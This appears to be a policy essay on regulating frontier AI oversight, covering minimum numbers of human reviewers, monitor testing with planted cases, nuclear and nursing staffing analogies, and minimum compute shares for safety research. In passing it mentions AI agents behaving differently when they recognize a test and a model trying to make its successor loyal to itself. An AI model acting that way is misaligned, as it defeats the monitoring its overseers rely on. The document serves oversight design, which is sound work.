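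A planning duty also needs officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* finds that technical and legal vocabularies often don't match well enough for regulators to challenge AI providers' self-assessments. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think that management-based strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection. Relying on a planning duty alone would be risky for AI, where regulators have had less practice.

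### A floor for everyone or approval case by case

A government could go further and approve each company's level of risk. The AI Futures Project compares this approach with minimum shares of compute. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk a company's operations would create over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies.

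Approval fits the danger better than a compute floor does. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The company could meet a compute floor and still leave that model running, whereas assessors would hold a higher estimate of the company's risk until it withdrew the model and dealt with the problem. Approval also rewards precautions that don't show up in a compute budget, such as giving a named person the power to withdraw a model. The AI Futures Project adds that a constant share of compute slows development mostly while capabilities are lower, when extra time is worth less.

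The argument for floors is largely that they are harder for the government to abuse or mismanage. A floor applies to all frontier companies equally, so officials can't easily use it to punish a company they dislike. Clear-cut violations also make bribery easier to expose, whereas nobody can prove that an assessor's suspiciously low estimate was biased. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to pressure assessors, and worries that a poorly run approval system could crowd out cruder rules that are harder to game. It suggests starting with simpler rules and moving towards approval as the government gets better at it.

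This comparison rests on reasoning about incentives, since neither system exists for AI, and it applies only partly to staffing. Unlike a percentage, a requirement of 40 reviewers weighs more heavily on small companies, because 40 people are 0.8% of a workforce of 5,000 but 20% of a workforce of 200. And a biased official who can't change the number can still apply the definitions unevenly, for instance by accepting one company's contractors as reviewers and rejecting another's.

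### How American regulators revise control-room crews

The United States has required a minimum number of people to supervise nuclear reactors for more than 40 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the operators who run reactors and the senior operators who direct them. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it required only one person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026).

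In 1980 the NRC told plants to keep a senior operator in the control room at all times, except when the reactor was in cold shutdown. It required at least two senior operators on each site so that one could stay in the control room while the shift supervisor walked around the plant. By 1982 a substantial majority of plants already met the new staffing levels through their own reactors' technical specifications, according to an NRC paper from that year. The NRC published the rule in July 1983, and it took effect in January 1984, according to the agency's *Task HF1*. The NRC had effectively tried out its numbers for several years before it required them of all plants.

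Paragraph (m) of section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations sets minimum crews by the number of reactors and what each reactor is doing, so it is a small formula in the form of a table. The NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* makes the paragraph a condition of every operating license, so a plant with too few operators violates its license. Most of the laws adopted so far for AI developers don't provide a license that could include such a condition.

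The minimum crew sizes stayed the same as the work grew. The NRC's *Issue 175* describes how later rules added fire brigades, emergency duties and reporting deadlines. In 1986 the agency also encouraged plants to let one of the required senior operators double as the shift technical advisor, the engineer who helps the crew understand an unfolding accident. Events at some plants then raised doubts about whether the minimum crew was enough. An AI staffing rule could go wrong in the same way if it let a reviewer on duty also answer customer complaints or write code.

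A nuclear plant that wants a smaller crew can ask for an exemption. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) sets out how its staff should judge these requests. For someone drafting an AI standard, the most important evidence is a task analysis, which breaks down what the crew has to do, and a validation test, in which real crews work through demanding situations on a simulator to see whether they can cope.

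NuScale, which designs small reactors, used both kinds of evidence to remove the dedicated technical advisor. The NRC's staff accepted its plan after reviewing a task analysis and the results of a staffing test. They also relied on features of the control-room displays, the reactor's lower dependence on operator action, the training program and a second senior operator who could help the supervisor. Another factor was that the crew would have ample time to call for outside help before any safety function was in danger. The time the reactor would give a smaller crew to recover from a mistake mattered as much to the decision as the test did.

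A newer set of regulations, Part 53, makes this approach the normal route for the plants it covers. The NRC explains that the old table, written for large water-cooled reactors, could require too many or too few operators at a plant of another design. Under Part 53, the applicant proposes the number, positions and qualifications of its operators and supports the proposal with analysis. Once the agency approves the plan, the company's own estimate becomes binding, because *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires it to keep the crew the plan describes. Part 53 also has separate operator rules for plants that can control an accident without relying on people.

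Some staffing requirements remain even here. At a plant with specifically licensed operators, a senior operator must approve any emergency departure from the license. Every plan must explain how the crew can reach someone with engineering expertise, which the eCFR defines as familiarity with the plant plus a relevant degree or professional license. The NRC's reviewers check how quickly that person can respond.

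AI regulators could sensibly borrow the nuclear sequence of a default staffing number, an exemption for a company that can prove it needs fewer people, and a duty to keep whatever number the agency approves. But they would have to move faster than the NRC, which took 22 years to get from its staffing rule to the 2005 guidance on exemptions, and about as long again to reach Part 53. The delay is tolerable for reactors because their designs change slowly. A developer that replaces its main model twice a year would need an answer within weeks, from an agency with the staff to judge the evidence.

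### Whether AI monitors should count

Developers will say, often correctly, that software can do much of the reviewing, as it already does at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project expects that AI systems could assist auditors and in some cases do the auditing themselves. It notes that AI has one advantage over people, because an auditor can shut it down and wipe its memory after it has seen confidential material.

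A monitor shouldn't count as a reviewer, because a company could then meet a minimum number of human reviewers by running more copies of the monitor. It can reasonably reduce the work that people have to do. If a monitor correctly clears half of the 2,000 flagged tasks, 1,000 remain, and the company needs 20 reviewers instead of 40. But a monitor that wrongly dismisses half of the tasks reduces the number of reviewers by the same amount, so the reduction doesn't show that the monitor is accurate.

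So the evidence has to cover the cases the monitor does not pass on. An outside tester could plant serious violations among ordinary activity and count how many the monitor misses. If the monitor catches all 300 planted cases, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of cases like those. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 planted cases, if the monitor again catches them all. People should also check a random sample of what the monitor let through, since real violations may not resemble the planted ones.

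This test is harder for AI than for a control room because an AI agent, unlike a reactor, might try to deceive its operators by behaving differently when it recognizes a test. Developers may also tune a monitor to the known test cases until its score is a poor guide to how it performs on others. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, starts from the premise that metrics degrade under this kind of pressure and argues that oversight systems have to detect when their own instruments are failing. For a staffing exemption, that would mean using test cases that the developer has never seen, from someone the developer doesn't control.

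How much a second check adds also depends on whether it misses the same violations as the first. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of serious violations will together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same violations. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may well share its blind spots. A company that wants to replace a human check with an automated one should therefore have to test the two together and report how often both miss the same case.

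The NuScale decision suggests also requiring that the system stay safe when the smaller crew is slow or wrong. For AI, the obvious way to do this is to pause an agent automatically when a serious alarm sounds or the monitor breaks down, and to keep it paused until a person decides otherwise. A shortage of reviewers then delays the company's work. If the agent instead keeps running while the alarm waits in a queue, a reduction in staff is much harder to defend. An approval should also cover only one particular monitor watching one particular model, and lapse when the company substantially changes either.

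There is good reason to require a minimum number of people however much oversight is automated. Somebody outside the software has to be able to override a pause, restart a run or close a serious alarm, and to answer for the decision afterwards. That person can still be wrong, as Anthropic learned when its reviewers dismissed warnings that turned out to be sound. A plausible starting point, based on the NRC's reasoning from 1980, is two qualified people on duty at all times, one to watch and one free to investigate. The NRC's staffing criteria for large reactors also call for enough licensed staff to fill five rotating shifts, so keeping two people on duty would mean employing ten.

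## Setting a minimum number of human reviewers

Two people on duty can respond to an alarm, but they can't read much of what a frontier developer's agents do. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screens every action before it runs. If a legislature also wants people to check some of this work, it needs to require more than two reviewers, and how many more depends heavily on definitions.

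### Who counts

The basic definition of a human reviewer is someone paid to check AI outputs who can escalate or block them. Read loosely, it could soon cover many of an AI company's engineers. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* explains that this means a person mainly reviews and approves the result. An engineer who approves Claude's code all day checks AI outputs for a living, but her goal is to finish a product. A staffing rule should count only people whose job is to find problems and whose pay doesn't depend on how fast the work ships.

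If four engineers each spend ten hours a week on a review queue, the law should count them as one full-time equivalent, because together they do the work of one person on a 40-hour week. Counting full-time equivalents still overstates the amount of checking, because full-time staff also have meetings, training and holidays. It would be better to count the hours people spend on the queue.

Contractors can serve as reviewers if they see the same records as employees and can stop the same systems. Review by a customer is a harder case. Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026, its software still looks for serious misuse of its models, but the alerts go to the business customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer then has to provide the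 staff to review them. A bank's compliance officers may well be better placed to read the bank's confidential information, but they don't work for Anthropic, and they see only their own bank's traffic. A sensible rule would leave them out of the developer's count, and would leave their alerts out of the developer's workload only if the customer had agreed in writing to review them. Without that condition, a developer could lower its own minimum by passing the alerts to customers who ignore them.

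For reviewers' qualifications, a drafter could start from the existing grades for content moderators. The Chinese Institute of Electronics' *Vocational Skill Level Standard for Internet Content Review* (2020) divides moderators into junior, intermediate and senior grades. Reviewing agents takes different skills, though, such as reading code and system logs, and the job is too new for a degree to be strong evidence of skill. A better test would be a practical exam in which candidates search real transcripts for violations that an examiner has planted.

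The definition of a reviewer needs a separate requirement for authority, because someone who must get a product manager's permission to pause an agent can only report the problem and wait. The statute could count only people whose accounts let them pause an agent themselves, which an inspector can test in a few minutes.

### What the number should grow with

US aviation rules set the minimum number of flight attendants by the number of seats on the plane. The smallest planes need none, other planes with up to 50 seats need one, and planes with 51 to 100 seats need two. Each additional 50 seats, or part of 50, requires one more, so a plane with 180 seats needs four even when it flies half empty. Seat count is a good basis for the minimum because anyone can check it and it reflects the hardest task the crew may face, evacuating everyone on board.

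China has applied ratios to online video, which is closer to AI. In November 2020, a notice from its broadcasting regulator set a minimum of one front-line reviewer for every 50 live rooms on livestreaming platforms (Zhao, 2020, *Stronger management urged over livestreaming platforms*). At that ratio, 30,000 agents would need 600 reviewers. If 600 have to be on duty at all times, a company whose staff work 35 hours a week must employ 2,880, because a week has 168 hours. A drafter who borrows the ratio therefore has to specify whether it counts reviewers employed or reviewers on duty.

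China's January 2019 rules on short videos required platforms to set up review teams and vet every video before publication (TechNode, 2019). In principle, a platform was to have at least one reviewer for every 1,000 new videos a day. At that minimum, reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day would have about 29 seconds per video. That may be enough time to review a clip of someone dancing, but it is too little to judge whether an agent's change to a security system is safe.

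An industry association, not a government department, issued these norms, as the law firm Guantao notes in *The "Strictest" New Rules on Short-Video Review*. But Xinjiang's broadcasting bureau cites them as a basis for its draft rules on online video services. In an inspection checklist, Beijing's bureau has its inspectors look for a review team "suited to the business" but gives no ratio.

AI agents have no equivalent of a seat. A standard can't be based on the number of users for agents that work inside the company, because they have no outside users. The number of agents is easy to report but also easy to manipulate, because an agent that launches 50 helpers could count as one agent or as 51. It also ignores what the agents do. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting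 directly, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27 percent to 65 percent of the tools agents use. A required ratio of reviewers to agents would have stayed the same despite that change.

The number of flagged cases tracks reviewers' workload better, but it depends on the detector. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. With Claude Fable 5, the system finds 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. Ignoring false alarms, a company that switched from the more expensive detector to the cheaper one would reduce its required staff by about a fifth, even though its users' behavior hadn't changed.

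Releases are a suitable unit for the testing of new models, where a statute could require a certain number of person-days per model. Actions are the best available unit for daily monitoring, where releases are no use, because reviewers examine actions and the company's own logs record them. The statute would have to exclude trivial actions, such as opening a file.

### A worked example

Imagine a statute that requires people to review a random sample of agents' actions. Only the first of these figures comes from a company:

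- 30,000 agents run at once, as on Anthropic's platform.
- Each agent takes 20 reviewable actions an hour (assumed).
- People review 1 percent of the actions (assumed).
- Each review takes two minutes (assumed).
- A reviewer works 35 hours a week and spends all of them reviewing (assumed).

The agents take 600,000 reviewable actions an hour, of which people must review 6,000. At two minutes each, these reviews take 12,000 minutes, so 200 reviewers must be on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes 33,600 hours of work, or 960 full-time staff.

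The required number of reviewers is *A* × *a* × *p* × (*t* / 60) × (168 / *h*), where *A* is the number of agents, *a* is the number of reviewable actions each agent takes per hour, *p* is the share of those actions that people review, *t* is the number of minutes each review takes, and *h* is the number of hours each reviewer works per week.

Several of the assumptions are probably too generous to the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from this platform, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, and counting them all as reviewable would raise the number of reviewers to roughly 2,150. If reviewers spent 25 of their 35 hours on the queue, the original estimate of 960 reviewers would rise to 1,344.

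The share of actions sampled matters far more than the length of each review. Reviewing 0.1 percent of actions takes 96 people, and reviewing 10 percent takes 9,600. At an assumed annual cost of $150,000 per person, that is about $14 million a year for the smaller sample and $1.4 billion for the larger. A legislature could carefully debate whether a review takes two minutes or three and still lose control of the number of reviewers through the clause on sampling.

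Reviewers could check the cases that monitoring picks out instead of a random sample. Mint also gives figures for Anthropic's monitoring, which blocks about one decision in 47,000, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most urgent cases a week to a person. The table estimates the staff needed to review each of these, using assumed review times and a 35-hour week.

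| What people must review | Items per week | Minutes each (assumed) | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases now escalated to people | 50 | 60 | 2 |
| Blocked actions | about 4,800 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.1 percent of actions | 100,800 | 2 | 96 |
| All flagged transcripts | 100,000 | 10 | about 480 |
| 1 percent of actions | 1,008,000 | 2 | 960 |
| 10 percent of actions | 10,080,000 | 2 | 9,600 |

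So the same agents could justify a minimum of two reviewers or of nearly ten thousand.

The largest team would not necessarily catch the most violations. If people review a random share *p* of actions, their chance of seeing at least one action from a violation spread over *k* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When they review 1 percent of actions, that chance is 1 percent for a violation of one action, just under 10 percent for ten actions, and 50 percent for about 69. The 960 reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless work. Reviewing fifty cases a week might reveal more, if the software that chooses them is good at it.

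A random sample can measure how often that software misses a violation, and the sample doesn't have to be a set percentage of actions. As when testing a monitor, finding no violations in 3,000 random actions shows with about 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, whether the agents took a million actions or a billion. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 100 hours, or three people for a week. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 actions and about 286 people for a week. A drafter should therefore start from the rate of missed violations the public can accept. Even the stricter rate would allow about 1,000 missed violations a week on this platform, which might be tolerable for minor breaches but not for serious ones.

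The statute needs to require night cover only for the people who answer alarms. The company would still need 960 people to review the sampled actions, but they could all work day shifts because those actions could wait until morning. Alarms have to be answered at any hour. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

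### Publishing the numbers first

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish the number of people who moderate their content in each official EU language, and their qualifications, but it doesn't set a minimum number. The breakdown by language is useful because a platform with 1,000 moderators gives Estonian users little protection if none of them reads Estonian. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a count of reviewers by task and shift, which would show if a company had a large testing team but nobody watching its agents at night.

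There is little public data on safety staffing at AI developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from a film, *The AI Doc*, that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. Without a definition of either group, a drafter can't do much with these figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether oversight keeps up. If developers had to report metrics like these for a year or two, along with review times and queue lengths, a regulator could replace most of the assumptions in the worked example with data.

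### What nurse ratios achieved

Hospitals have tried legal staffing ratios long enough to show some results. California passed its law in 1999 and began applying ratios in 2004. Since 2005, a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward there may have no more than five patients. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) compared hospitals that already met the standard when the law passed with those that had to hire. Staffing rose in the hospitals that had fallen short, but their measured patient safety did not clearly improve.

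The results from Queensland, Australia, are more encouraging. In 2016 the state required certain public hospitals to have, on average, at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals under the rule with 28 others, before the change and two years after it. The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by about 11 percent in the hospitals under the rule and did not change significantly in the comparison hospitals. The researchers estimated that the extra nurses cost about A$33 million and that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about A$69 million.

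This is better evidence than most, but the state chose which hospitals the rule covered, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of the gain. Much of the remaining research compares hospitals at one point in time. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* summarizes a review of 35 studies for England's health guidance body. The review linked lower staffing to more deaths and falls, but almost all of the studies made this kind of comparison.

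*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in Catalonia, found that patients with at least about 90 percent of the nursing hours they needed had a 59 percent lower risk of dying in hospital. Differences in how sick the patients were may explain part of this large effect. Sicker patients are more likely to die, and because they need more nursing hours, they are also more likely to count as understaffed when the number of nurses on the ward is the same.

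*Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) partly avoided this problem by comparing the same wards on different days in three hospitals. An extra registered nurse shift was associated with about 10% lower odds of a death, while extra healthcare support workers made no detectable difference. For AI, this supports setting strict qualifications for reviewers over requiring a large number of cheap ones.

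A ratio also has to be enforced. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, which is lenient by international standards, yet only 63 percent of the country's larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

Comparing AI reviewers to nurses is reasonable up to a point. Part of a nurse's job is to notice that a patient is getting worse and act in time, and a nurse with ten patients notices less. But nurses also treat their patients, whereas reviewers mostly just watch. Patients rarely try to hide their symptoms, as an AI system might, and a ward can't grow tenfold in a month, as an AI workload could. Hospitals also see enough deaths for researchers to tell whether a ratio helped. Nobody could run the Queensland study on AI catastrophes, which will hopefully always be too rare to provide the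 data.

### Whether more reviewers catch more

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) gives the most pessimistic answer. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government, such as the risk scores judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. On his reading of the research, people can't reliably do any of the kinds of oversight these policies expect. One well-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Green thinks the policies do more harm than good, because they make people comfortable with bad algorithms and shift the blame for errors onto the frontline workers who oversee them.

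His evidence concerns officials who use an algorithm to make their own decisions. A trained reviewer whose only job is to look for violations might do better. Still, his argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants the law to require a minimum number of reviewers on the assumption that people will catch what machines miss.

At software companies, AI output is already outgrowing the capacity of the people who check it. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

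The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Automated review rose from about 19 percent of changes to 84 percent.

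A fixed minimum would not have revealed any of this. The company had 50 percent more reviewers at the end than at the start, so it would still have met any minimum it met in 2025. But it would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had to keep the load per reviewer constant.

But it isn't clear that the extra reviewers would have improved the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. One explanation is that much of the earlier human review caught little. Another is that these measures are too crude. He and colleagues warn that they miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Automated reviewers do miss bugs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic looked back at bugs that people had missed and that led to incidents on claude.ai, and found that its automated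 review would have caught about a third of them.

False alarms make the reviewer's job harder still. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 78 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it produces 780 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. A reviewer then sees about 13 false alarms for every real one, and after a few weeks most people would start to expect the next alarm to be false. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 percent of whom report burnout. Hiring more reviewers would give each one fewer alarms to check, but most of those alarms would still be false.

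*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) argues against rules that make people approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily improving safety. Such rules would cost Anthropic money, so it isn't a neutral judge. But the evidence on silent approvals suggests it has a point, since people who have to approve everything will probably start approving without checking.

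### Workload limits and planted cases

A better rule would limit each reviewer's workload and test whether the reviewing works. If the law assumes two minutes per review, it should cap each reviewer at 30 reviews an hour and require the company to slow its agents or hire more reviewers when the queue exceeds what its staff can clear. At the software company, a cap at the 2025 workload would have forced management to double the number of reviewers or merge less code, rather than let the quality of review fall.

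A cap can't ensure that reviewers pay attention, so the second part is to test them with planted cases, as an outside tester would test a monitor. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted cases, their true catch rate is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. If they catch eight of ten, the range is about 49 to 94 percent, which is too wide to justify firing a reviewer or penalizing a company. The law should therefore require scoring the whole team over several months.

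Planted cases can also show whether extra staff would help. The company could give some reviewers half the usual load for a month and compare their catch rate with that of the other reviewers. If the rate rises from 60 to 85 percent, the team was overworked and a higher minimum is justified. If it stays at 60, the reviewers need better tools, more context or different training, and hiring more of them would mostly add cost.

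Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted cases, and, as with monitors, a high score is weak evidence that they would catch other kinds of violations. A low score is much more informative, since a team that misses obvious planted violations will presumably miss subtle real ones.

Green would require government agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it. A drafter could adapt this by letting reviewers count toward the minimum only while their team meets a set catch rate. If a team kept failing even with a lighter workload and better tools, the company would have to revoke its agents' permission to take the actions that the reviewers can't judge.

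## Setting a minimum share of compute or budget

Human reviewers depend on monitoring software, which needs computing power, as does much of the research that improves it. Several proposals therefore set a minimum for compute or money and let the company decide the number of people. The best-known share so far is the 20 percent that OpenAI itself promised and reportedly never delivered.

### OpenAI's promise

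In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024 it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received close to 20 percent. Its compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute.

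OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike publicly. They wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development. Kahn's anonymous sources all agreed that there was a shortage, though one disagreed with the others about when it began.

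Nobody at OpenAI seems to have formally cancelled the pledge. Managers turned down the safety team's requests one at a time, and the sources thought only Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had enough influence to win those arguments. He did not help direct the team after November 2023. With a legal minimum, the team's share would not depend on winning such arguments. That is probably the best reason to have one, whether or not a court could have enforced the original promise.

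### Twenty percent of what

A minimum share needs to specify the total that the percentage applies to. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate its 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth.

These readings give very different results when a company is growing fast. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the year of its pledge, then 200, 400 and 800 over the next three years, for a total of 1,500 units.

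| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the first year's compute, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3 percent |
| 20 percent of the first year's compute, repeated every year | 80 | 5.3 percent |
| 20 percent of each year's compute | 300 | 20 percent |

The words "secured to date" fit the two smaller readings better, since in 2023 a company has not yet secured the chips it will order in 2026. Even the smallest reading requires 5 units a year if the company spreads them evenly. A team that received 1 to 2 percent of all compute would have had 1 to 2 units in the first year and 2 to 4 in the second, both below 5. But the company could have said it was saving most of the compute for the fourth year, and nobody could have proved it wrong until that year was over.

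"Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that a company has ordered but not received. Anthropic's accounts show how large that difference can be. The company filed publicly to sell shares on October 26, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the supply deals in the filing at roughly $800 billion, running into 2036. Some of that money is conditional, but 20 percent of the deals would still be many times larger than 20 percent of the chips in use.

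A better denominator is all the computing a developer does in a given period, including on rented chips and chips held by subsidiaries. The law should count operations, because counting chips would let a company give its safety team the oldest ones. If a company has 80 new chips and 20 old ones, and each new chip is four times as fast, the old chips are 20 percent of the fleet but do only about 6 percent of the computing. Counting dollars has a similar problem. Anthropic pays more per unit for compute it buys at short notice, so a company could meet a spending share with less computing by charging its short-notice rentals to the safety budget.

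If the minimum share is measured over four years, a company can put off the work until the systems it worries about already exist. A monthly minimum could force it to interrupt a large training run that needs most of its chips. A drafter could require, for example, 10 percent over a year and at least 5 percent in every quarter, which leaves some room for large runs without letting the company postpone the whole obligation to the end of the year.

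### The proposed shares

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A budget covers salaries as well as chips, so a company could meet this share partly by hiring. "Ethical use" is also much broader than oversight. A project on bias in lending decisions could count toward that third without helping anyone catch a misbehaving agent.

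The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of compute for safety research that starts at about 5 percent and could rise to about 25 percent. Companies could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The proposal includes a second minimum, perhaps 70 percent, for external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. If the two minimums were 25 and 70 percent, a company would have 5 percent of its compute left for making its models more capable.

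This package is mainly meant to slow the development of dangerous capabilities. Most of the slowing comes from the minimum share of compute that companies must use for external inference, which still lets them earn money. At 100 percent, this requirement would amount to a pause on training new frontier models. But a company could get around it by selling inference to an outside firm that uses the models to generate training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

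Neither the third nor the 25 percent comes from an estimate of how much safety research the danger calls for. The AI Futures Project presents its percentages as examples and wants the government to adjust them as it measures how fast capabilities are advancing. The project also recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent, since someone has to work out the details before the number matters much. Senator Becker's planned percentage in California would apply to research, yet another denominator.

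### What one developer's accounts show

Anthropic's filing is the most detailed public record of how a frontier developer divides its compute. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, compared with at most 44 percent a year earlier. Free access to Claude accounted for at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

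The filing does not break down that $5.93 billion. According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload." A separate Anthropic post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, treats the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track, and includes a snapshot of the company's figures. Reuters reports that safety received about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 percent of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself.

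Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of what each proposal would require of Anthropic for the first six months of 2026. The amounts below treat the whole $5.93 billion as research compute, which overstates it somewhat.

| Share | Denominator | Amount over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent, Anthropic's estimate for safety in one week | Research compute | About $0.36 billion |
| 5 percent, first safety minimum of the AI Futures Project | All compute | $0.45 billion |
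| One third, as Bengio and colleagues propose | Research and development (compute only) | About $1.98 billion |
| 25 percent, later safety minimum of the AI Futures Project | All compute | $2.24 billion |
| 70 percent, minimum for external inference | All compute | $6.27 billion |

A quarter is a heavier burden than a third here because it applies to a larger total. Anthropic's 6 percent is about 4 percent of all its compute, which would be slightly below the 5 percent minimum even if unpublished work counted. A 5 percent minimum would therefore change fairly little at Anthropic, while a 25 percent minimum would multiply its safety compute by about six.

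The external inference minimum would change far more. Paying and free users together received at most 34 percent of the compute, so their share would have to double. Everything Anthropic spends on improving its models would have to fit into $0.45 billion. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so it could probably sell much of the extra capacity, though perhaps not all of it at today's prices.

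These shares also change quickly. Gan collects estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the share rose. If a legislature based its minimum on one company's accounts for one year, the number could be badly wrong for other companies or later years.

### Telling safety work from capability work

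A developer could meet any of these shares on paper by relabeling what it already does. Much of the relabeling would be honest. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do harm and a better product. A study of why a model cheats on programming tasks may lead to a model that cheats less and programs better.

Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 go to work that only improves safety, 10 to work that improves both safety and capability, and 84 to work that only improves capability. The same allocation gives a safety share of 6 percent if the mixed work counts as capability, 11 percent if the company splits it evenly, and 16 percent if all of it counts as safety. In its own estimate, Anthropic counted work that advanced both equally as capability work, so its 6 percent is conservative in that respect. But the estimate relies on best-effort labels,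 as Gan points out, and Anthropic had no quota to meet when its staff applied them. A company two points short of a legal minimum would have a strong reason to count more of its work as safety.

Researchers disagree about how often safety and capability work overlap. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one position, the "capability-independent safety hypothesis," which holds that researchers can do most of the important safety work with theory or with old, small models such as GPT-2, and that capability research contributes little to it. If so, classifying work as safety or capability would be fairly easy, but there would be little reason to require a large share of a frontier developer's compute, since the best safety research would hardly need it. If safety research does need frontier models, a compute minimum makes more sense but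 is harder to police. The experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team is some evidence that it does need them, because a shortage of compute reportedly held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Counting a company's papers could overstate the share of its work that goes to safety. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, notes that frontier developers rarely share research that improves their best models, while many still publish safety work. A developer that devoted 5 percent of its effort to safety might therefore appear, from its publications, to do little else.

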